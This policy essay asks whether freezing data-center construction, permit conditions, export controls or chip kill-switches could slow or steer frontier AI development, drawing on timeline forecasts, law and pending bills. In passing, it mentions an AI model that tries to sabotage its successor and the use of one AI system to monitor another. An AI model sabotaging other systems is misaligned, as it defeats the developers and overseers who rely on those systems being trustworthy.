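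The forecasters have also changed their minds about when the milestone would arrive without a freeze. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected. The project's later *How to pace the US frontier* gives team medians ranging from 2027 to 2030.

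These changes weaken the case that a freeze would delay the automated coder by nine years. If the automated coder is expected in mid-2028, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come only a year and a half before it, much like the 2029 freeze in the original run. A ban on new approvals would limit compute even later, because sites already under construction would keep opening. On the shorter forecasts, the automated coder could arrive before such a ban stopped compute from growing. The ban would then mainly lengthen the period after the automated coder arrives, which grew from 1.33 years to about four in the run with the 2029 freeze.

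The AI Futures Project revised the model again in the summer of 2026. The earlier version used METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. The new version can also use companies' revenue or how much AI speeds up programmers, and it takes into account that a company has to use compute for training before a better algorithm improves its models.

Using a version that included this change, a forecaster estimated that if a company lost nine-tenths of its research compute, progress would take about six times as long as it would if the company's compute had merely stopped growing. The forecaster gave an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. Refusing to let someone build cannot cause such a loss, because cutting existing compute means taking running chips away from their owners.

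### A simpler model that gives compute more weight

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a similar conclusion with far fewer assumptions. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and companies find better algorithms by running experiments:

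growth rate of efficiency = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here E is experiment compute, A is the efficiency reached so far, and k, λ and β are positive constants. Dividing by A^β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

When experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows steadily too, and time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons. If compute stops growing, the numerator of the fraction stays fixed while the denominator keeps rising, so progress slows each year but never stops.

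Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. OpenAI was already planning for this slowdown, and a full freeze on new compute would cause longer delays.

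The dates no longer hold up, because by early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland put the doubling time at about four months, not seven. The proportional relationship could still hold, but the evidence for it is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family share algorithms and differ mainly in compute. They found that time horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some leveling off at the top, but they do not consider this result decisive.

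The assumption most open to challenge is that only compute limits research. If AI systems could replace human researchers and speed up progress without more chips, the relationship between compute and progress would no longer hold. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes this won't happen.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

The most common objection to limiting compute is that algorithms improve without new data centers. One widely used estimate is that these improvements multiply the useful work from a given amount of training compute by 2.8 each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5. At these rates, a fixed stock of chips would do 22 to 43 times as much useful work after three years. Some critics of moratoriums expect that a single machine will eventually do what now takes a data center.

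But these gains came while compute was growing quickly, and that growth helped produce them. Researchers find improvements by trying many ideas, most of which fail, so they find fewer with less compute. The value of some ideas also becomes clear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Researchers at MIT FutureTech found that the switch made training 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. If the pattern continued up to 10^23, the gain would be about 20,000-fold. Researchers limited to small experiments would have seen a useful improvement but missed how important it was.

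Informal estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that depends on growing compute range from about half to 90 percent. If the share is half, a compute freeze would slow progress fourfold, which matches the AI Futures Model's rough calculation. If it is 90 percent, a freeze would nearly stop progress. Nobody has measured the share directly, and it may differ between kinds of improvement.

A chip shortage would also give companies more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips. A few people worry that a ban would push developers toward approaches they now neglect. That seems possible, but most of those approaches would probably run on the same chips and benefit from more of them.

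### Tools built around a model

A company can make a model more useful without retraining it, through work that needs no planning permission and that satellites can't detect. Much of the recent progress in coding has come from "harnesses", the software that lets a model open files, run programs and check the results. A basic harness may take only a few hundred lines of code. Early tests suggest that giving an agent written instructions for a particular kind of job raises the share of tasks it completes by about 16 percentage points.

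Some of the gains require a lot of inference, though. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and a reliable checker can recognize a correct answer. Two independent attempts succeed 75 percent of the time, and three succeed 87.5 percent of the time. Reaching 99 percent with the same model takes seven attempts, which use seven times as much compute as one. The method would still be available in a compute shortage, but it would be more expensive.

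One supporter of moratoriums guesses that better tools might make a fixed model two or three times as effective, but not ten. A gain of that size would be enough to change many jobs during a freeze. A limit on compute is therefore likely to do less to slow AI's effect on employment than to delay models far more capable than today's.

### Cheaper models catching up

A limit on the largest sites would also achieve less if small developers could soon match large ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that they will. It compares a leading developer with one that spends $1,000 on training each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, which raise the small developer's effective compute about fourfold a year. The leading developer also increases its spending each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

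The leader pulls ahead at first, but extra compute brings diminishing returns. In the formula used, ten times more compute removes about 30 percent of a model's avoidable error in predicting text, so the leader's extra spending removes less as the remaining error falls. The gap peaks about three years after a $1,000 model was the best available, then shrinks. With an older formula for the returns to compute, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

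The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that cost 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens (small pieces of text) to run were quickly catching up with the best models on a standard test. For models that are cheap to train, the data were inconclusive, and their gap with the best models may even have been growing. They also doubt that the argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from text written by other models, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. Most frontier developers now train that way. A small advantage can also decide a contest, such as that between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

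How fast others catch up also depends partly on the leaders' progress. Cheap models improve because algorithms do, and developers with large computers find many of the best algorithms. Smaller companies also train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distill and fewer new methods to copy. It still estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped, so a national freeze would give only limited time even if no compute moved abroad.

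Export controls are the closest thing to a real test of limiting compute. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) forecast that restricted chips could make training about ten times as expensive for Chinese developers by 2027. It expected this to keep them away from the frontier, but to delay their access to any given capability by only two to three years, as long as better algorithms spread freely. On this view, a limit on compute determines who gets a capability first and delays when others get it.

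### What developers have reported

Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, but one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. In October 2026 the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company had seen no significant speedup in its overall progress.

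This supports the view that automated coding alone does not remove the need for compute, though it gives no way to separate the effect of the chips from that of the organizational changes. A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is in tension with the earlier account, because if Kavukcuoglu is right, AI labor may be starting to do what previously took more people. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that relied on them during a freeze would have another use for its limited compute.

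Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, might lose access to the Nvidia chips it has used in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for chips in many such data centers. Unnamed sources cited in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access entirely.

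That is only an expectation so far, and Moonshot could find other chips. It also concerns a company losing compute it already uses, so it is more like the nine-tenths cut than a construction freeze. Still, people inside an AI company who had to plan around a shortage expected slower releases and did not expect better algorithms to make up the difference.

### Pace and particular choices

All of these estimates concern the pace of AI development, or how soon a model with a given level of ability exists. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately controlling that pace.

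The public might care just as much about a developer's particular choices, such as whether to release a model, which requests it should refuse, who may use it without safeguards, and what to do if it misbehaves in testing. A company still makes these decisions after its compute stops growing. When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable off the market in June 2026, no data center had to close. A construction freeze that month would have left the model on sale and existing data centers unchanged.

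Supply limits don't control how companies divide their compute. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of it to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Cutting Anthropic's share from about 60 percent in 2025 to 5 percent would reduce its research compute twelvefold, with every existing chip still running. The rule would slow new models far sooner than a freeze on new data centers, and it would stop companies from moving chips from customers to research.

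The proposal depends on auditors with deep access to the companies and on a government willing to penalize violations. It also still regulates the pace of development. The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed percentage adds most of its extra time while models are less capable, when slowing down matters less. The project would prefer a system in which outside experts assess each company's risks and the company has to keep them below a limit, provided governments could run it competently. To stay below the limit, a company might have to withdraw a model that tried to sabotage its successor, pay for closer monitoring, or choose a less efficient design that people can understand better. Reducing the supply of chips does not require companies to do any of these things.

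A compute shortage could even weaken some safeguards. Some safety research needs a lot of compute, and so does using one AI system to monitor another. A company with too few chips might cut these before it cut a product that earns money.

A freeze on new compute still limits which models a company can release, because the company cannot release a model it lacks the compute to train. More time between model generations also gives legislators, courts and safety researchers a chance to catch up with existing models. They may not use that time, which is why the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill ties the end of its freeze to new legislation.

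If researchers kept finding better algorithms during a freeze, companies could apply them to much more compute once it ended, and models might then improve unusually fast. The AI Futures Project raises this danger for international agreements that keep large amounts of compute from being used to make models more capable. The danger is smaller with a construction freeze because companies would still have to build the data centers afterward, but chips bought during the freeze and finished sites waiting for permission to open would shorten that delay.

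## Whether approvals can carry conditions on how the compute is used

A company short of chips still decides how to use the ones it has. The fourth premise is that a public body can govern that use as well as limit the supply, by approving a data center only on terms that cover the AI inside it. Governments already attach terms to data centers. The table sorts these terms by how far they reach from the site.

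| What the condition covers | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, water and buildings | Google's height limit and well monitoring in Hermantown | The city, state environmental agencies and sometimes neighbors who sue |
| Electricity costs | Ohio's minimum payments and exit fees | The state utility commission |
| Payments and jobs | Virginia's sales tax exemption, which normally requires a $150 million investment and 50 well-paid jobs | State tax and development agencies |
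| Reporting on computing | A European Union rule that operators report their server capacity along with their energy and water use | National governments |
| The models themselves | None known in a local permit or power contract | No local body; possibly a federal agency |

Approvals often carry conditions on a data center's local effects, and campaigners want more of them. The AI Now Institute advises towns that cannot ban data centers to issue conditional permits that require compliance with local plans for water, energy, heat, emissions and health. Its list also includes economic development and equity, which are the broadest items, and a town might interpret either one loosely enough to cover lost jobs.

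States are also adding conditions on electricity. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counts 27 states with bills that would make developers cover a data center's energy costs and report its usage. California, Ohio and Utah have enacted laws that go beyond the federal Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to keep those costs off household bills. President Trump was expected to announce in July 2026 that 23 governors had signed the pledge (Rowe, 2026, *WATCH LIVE*). The pledge is unenforceable, and Brookings wants binding requirements instead.

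Payments to host communities may become a federal matter too. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, has proposed that developers file a binding community benefit agreement or lose federal tax incentives, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

The United States briefly had a reporting rule aimed at AI computing itself. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department the location and total capacity of any AI cluster that could perform at least 10^20 calculations per second. Reaching that speed takes up to about 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the kind of calculation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

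Some towns object to what a data center would compute. Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, for example, has opposed one that would serve nuclear research at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* treats the township's opposition as a moral objection as well as a complaint about a bad deal. But the laboratory's partner is the University of Michigan, a state institution exempt from local zoning, so the township cannot set conditions on how the computing is used.

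### What a permit can lawfully demand

American courts let a local government make a developer deal with the problems its project causes, but they are suspicious when the government uses a permit to get something unrelated. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Supreme Court held that if a government demands land in return for a permit, the demand must have a real connection to a harm the project would cause and be roughly proportional to that harm. The Court later extended the test to demands for money.

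Suppose a campus will account for a tenth of the traffic on a road that needs a $5 million widening. The county can probably charge the developer about $500,000. It would have trouble defending a charge for the full $5 million or for a new library across town.

A rule about models doesn't take land or money, so these cases may not apply to it directly. State zoning law poses a similar obstacle, though, because it generally allows only conditions that address the effects of a land use. A model trained in Abilene affects people in Boston as much as it does people in Abilene. A board that required outside testing of every model trained at a site would therefore struggle to name a local effect that the testing addressed. The company might also argue that a rule on its model's output restricts speech, a claim that courts have barely tested.

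Even a lawful condition on the site would be easy to get around. If a town barred a company from training untested models there, the company could train them at another campus and use this one to serve customers. To change what the company builds, the condition would have to bind the company everywhere, but a town's claim to impose a condition weakens as the condition reaches further beyond the site.

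In contracts with host communities, developers often promise things that a permit could not require, and courts will usually hold both sides to the agreement. A town could ask for a yearly list of the companies renting the chips, or for a promise that those companies publish their safety policies. The town would need a site that the developer badly wanted and a way to detect a breach. The developer might also be unable to promise much. At Abilene, Crusoe would have needed Oracle to pass any promise about models on to OpenAI, which made them.

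### California's nuclear moratorium

The Supreme Court has ruled in a case where opponents doubted a state's stated reason for blocking a technology. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that California's real concern was radiation safety, which federal law allows only the federal government to regulate.

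The Court upheld the moratorium in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. It agreed that a state could not halt nuclear construction on safety grounds. But states had long decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the cost, and California had argued that plants might have to shut down early, at great expense, if spent fuel piled up with nowhere to go. The justices accepted this economic reason and declined to search for the legislature's true motive. They saw little point, since a state that wanted no nuclear plants could refuse each one on economic grounds anyway. The moratorium was still in force more than forty years later.

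The case is encouraging for a state or town that simply wants to refuse data centers. Water, noise and electricity costs are lawful grounds for refusal, and a government with good evidence on any of them may not have to defend its members' views on AI. A council rezoning land can expect more deference from the courts than a board deciding on a permit.

California's nuclear moratorium is a much less useful precedent for a town that wants to approve a data center with conditions on how the compute is used. The state could tie the moratorium to waste disposal because waste was the source of the economic risk. If a town refuses a data center over its water use and the developer solves the water problem, the town has no lawful reason left to refuse, regardless of what the models do. A town can reject a project on grounds like water use, but any conditions it sets have to follow from those grounds.

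Relying on other grounds also makes deliberation worse. Residents who fear for their jobs learn to testify about noise instead, because a board can act on noise. The board then weighs reasons other than the ones people care about most.

In one respect, states have more freedom over AI than they had over nuclear power. Congress has passed no law that reserves AI safety to the federal government, so a state legislature could for now block data centers and openly give AI as the reason. A town could do so only if its state had given it that power.

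### Federal efforts to override state and local rules

That freedom may not last. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Trump's December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with laws deemed onerous. In the March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would burden companies as little as possible. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on its proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws.

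The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Even so, pressure may work without a court victory. Colorado had one of the broadest state AI laws, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices.

These efforts target rules on AI, and the federal government has been far more cautious about interfering with state control over siting. The December order told officials drafting a national AI law to leave state rules on data center infrastructure largely alone. MultiState notes that Trump's orders to speed up federal permits do not displace state authority over land use, zoning or utilities.

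Developers cannot count on states to overrule towns for them. Many legislatures have done so to get housing built, but according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), they are unlikely to do the same for data centers because governors are joining the crackdown. Some states do restrict the reasons a municipality may give for refusing a permit, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. South Dakota, by contrast, has a law that stops the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban data centers, MultiState reports.

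Congress could still intervene, and Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. That law let towns decide where cell towers go but forbade them to refuse a tower because of the health effects of its radio waves if it met federal limits. A similar law for data centers could let towns keep considering noise and water but forbid them to refuse a data center over objections to AI.

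Some members of Congress want to protect local power instead. U.S. Representative Tom Barrett's *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026) would bar the federal government from preempting state and local authority over data center siting on land it doesn't own. Bresnahan's bill would make it harder for companies to sue municipalities that turn them down. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to make clear that a president cannot use emergency powers to set aside zoning laws.

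The leading bill on AI itself is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. If it passed as worded, a state probably could not legally require a campus's operator to accept outside audits as a condition of approval. In November Trahan called for the federal rules to be a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which should improve the chances of her approach there.

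### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Congress can regulate AI developers directly, so it does not have a town's difficulty in connecting a building to a model. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill from Senator Sanders, would make the connection by stopping construction until Congress had passed laws that do three things:

- **AI products:** the federal government reviews and approves them before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
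- **Economic gains:** policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- **Data centers:** new sites do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and affected communities can approve or reject them.

The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or server racks that use especially large amounts of power.

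The bill is much stricter than a local moratorium. It would stop campuses that are already under construction. It also bans upgrades and counts server racks as part of the data center, so it might prevent owners from installing newer chips, though it does not define an upgrade. An ordinary construction freeze allows both kinds of growth in compute. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws now, so almost all of these exports would stop at first.

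The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for federal action because towns acting alone cannot stop developers from moving their projects elsewhere, as one did when it took a project from Memphis across the state line.

The bill would also give companies a reason to help pass an AI law. They can now keep building while Congress debates, but under the bill every month without a law would cost them money. A later majority in Congress could remove that pressure by repealing the moratorium, or by passing a weak law and declaring the conditions met, since Congress itself would decide whether they were.

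A Congress willing to halt the industry's construction might also be willing to regulate AI directly, in which case the moratorium would add little. The best reply is that a pause is easier to agree on than a full AI law. Local councils have adopted pauses within days of a proposal and then spent months on the permanent rules, which supports this reply but also suggests that Congress may not finish the AI law on time.

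Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports would cover at least 11 subjects, which include water, noise, wages and financing, but not what the computers are doing or for whom.

Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and U.S. Senate records show that it went to the Commerce Committee. The Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS News, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Nine representatives cosponsored the House version (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Brookings reported in July that the bill had gained little support, but that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had called for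 a national moratorium. Pallone is in line to chair the committee in January. A moratorium would still have to pass the Senate and survive a possible veto from Trump, who wrote "Let Data Reign" in August.

### Offering speed or land in return for commitments

A government can also make conditions voluntary and reward developers who accept them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose fast-track reviews for projects that meet set criteria on clean energy, grid investment or taxes. A state could add a criterion about AI, for example that the operator let a public institute test its models before release. Developers who disliked the terms could use the ordinary process, so the criterion would probably be easier to defend in court than a mandatory condition. Many developers might accept the terms because even a three-month delay is expensive.

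No government appears to have tried this. Singapore used a similar method to choose among competing bids, but its criteria concerned energy, carbon and economic benefits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want cooperation on AI safety, but through agreements between democratic governments, separate from site approvals. The offer of a faster permit also does little for a developer unless the government controls the cause of the delay. For example, getting a permit six months early helps little if the campus will wait four years for power.

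The federal government came closest to tying site approval to conditions on AI models when it acted as a landlord. On January 14, 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to each identify at least three sites for very large AI data centers and lease them to private developers. The tenants would pay the full cost of construction, supply enough clean power, meet security standards and cooperate in evaluating their models for national security risks. A landlord doesn't have to show that each lease term offsets a local harm, so the limits on permit conditions hardly mattered.

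Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, apparently before any company had signed a lease under it, and replaced it with an order to speed up federal permits. The next day the Energy Department named four of its own sites for AI data centers, so the government was still offering land, but without the terms in Biden's order. If a developer had signed a lease during the six months that order was in force, the terms would have been part of a contract and harder to undo.

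### Conditions that stay with the chip

Export controls already limit who may use a data center's computers, which no local permit does. The November 2026 US rule that could end Moonshot's remote access to Nvidia chips requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department's authority applies to the chips wherever they are, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by moving to another county or country.

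The rule is a limited precedent for steering AI. It restricts access by nationality but leaves permitted customers free to train whatever models they like. The public also had little part in it, because the department issued it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a much broader control in the essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The control would let the world cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. Buterin would turn to it only if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every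 device, so the three bodies could not shut down one company's chips and leave a rival's running. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "pause button" in more detail. It combines limits built into chips, a registry that tracks chips from factory to user, and legal tools such as licenses and production caps. Some of the hardware is not ready to use. The pause button would block any training run above a set number of calculations. The threshold is based on calculations because regulators can measure them more easily than danger, and experts would revise it as algorithms improved.

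A 90% cut would slow AI far more than refusing new sites, but a town would have no part in it. The public would have to deliberate in advance about who should hold the keys and when to use them.

Chips already in service lack the component, so the plan would work only once new chips greatly outnumbered them. Suppose the world's stock grew 2.2-fold a year and every new chip had the component. Controllable chips would make up 55 percent of the stock after one year, 79 percent after two and 91 percent after three, so it would take about three years before nine-tenths of the stock could be switched off. A construction freeze would slow this, because owners could add controllable chips only by replacing old ones. If the freeze also banned upgrades, as the Sanders bill would, the old chips might stay in use for years. Someone who wants both a freeze and the ability to switch chips off would do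 better to require the component first.

### The risk of waiting

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large data centers, so governments could find and monitor them. Once trained, the model can run on a few chips. Its files take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy. On this argument, governments would have to act before anyone trained a dangerous model.

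Several trends are making such monitoring harder. Chips are spreading to more countries, through both ordinary sales and smuggling. Researchers are learning to train one model across many separate clusters. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year, according to the estimates that Barnett cites. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years at the lowest of those rates, or fewer than 30 in two years at the highest.

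Barnett recommends some relatively cheap steps now. Governments would require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers toward renting computing power from the cloud, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. They would also fund work on ways to tell training from inference without being too intrusive. Barnett argues that a government needs much the same tools to steer AI as to stop it.

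Giant campuses are the easiest data centers to monitor, so opponents who block them would make later control harder if the chips went to many small sites or abroad instead. But each new campus also adds to two of the obstacles to restraint that Barnett lists: society's growing dependence on AI and investments that assume continued progress. A state could reduce the monitoring problem by requiring operators to register their chips and accept location checks. That condition should be easier to defend than a rule about models because it concerns equipment on the site. A federal rule would work better, though, since chips can leave the state.

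Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return. That is a reason to start early, but it applies equally in any year, so a government can't use it to decide how much to give up now. The advice may also be politically unpopular with people who mainly fear the power of a few companies, because it would keep chips out of small buyers' hands.

### Regulating AI directly

Holly Buck's April 2026 essay in Jacobin objects to making AI policy through data centers at all. Moratoriums use the methods of neighborhood opposition, such as delay and red tape, against problems as large as job loss. Buck thinks the real task is to build democratic oversight of AI development, and that moratoriums will not do this. The record of permit conditions supports the claim about moratoriums, because no planning board or utility commission is known to have obtained any condition concerning an AI model.

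But direct regulation also faces obstacles. Federal officials have spent a year attacking state AI laws while mostly leaving siting to states and towns. For now, the public's legal authority is safest in siting decisions, which give it the least influence over models.

In Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), published the week after the midterms, University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq says he wants to build on the local fights. He traces the public's separate fears to one strategy, in which a few companies borrow heavily to build AI at enormous scale. If the strategy works, he expects it to do so mainly by replacing white-collar workers. Income would then shift from wages to capital, which most democracies tax less, leaving governments less money to help people who had lost their jobs. If it fails, the companies will probably ask for a rescue like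 that of 2008. With federal action blocked for now, Huq looks to states and localities for measures that could lead to national regulation.

Huq's view that large productivity gains are unlikely is open to dispute. If it is wrong, the companies could profit without relying so heavily on replacing workers. Either way, there is a case for acting above the local level. Lost wages and a shrinking tax base are not effects of a particular site, so no permit condition can address them, but a state can tax companies, regulate developers and set terms for every county at once.

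It is less clear that local fights lead to such laws. California and New York passed their laws on frontier developers in 2025, before most local moratoriums existed. New York's 2026 pause on data centers followed a wave of local resistance, but the resulting policies cover power, water and payments to towns. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that rules for data centers and rules for AI belong together. Bapna's *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* also calls for governments to tackle both at once. No state is known to have made permission to build depend on how a company develops its models.
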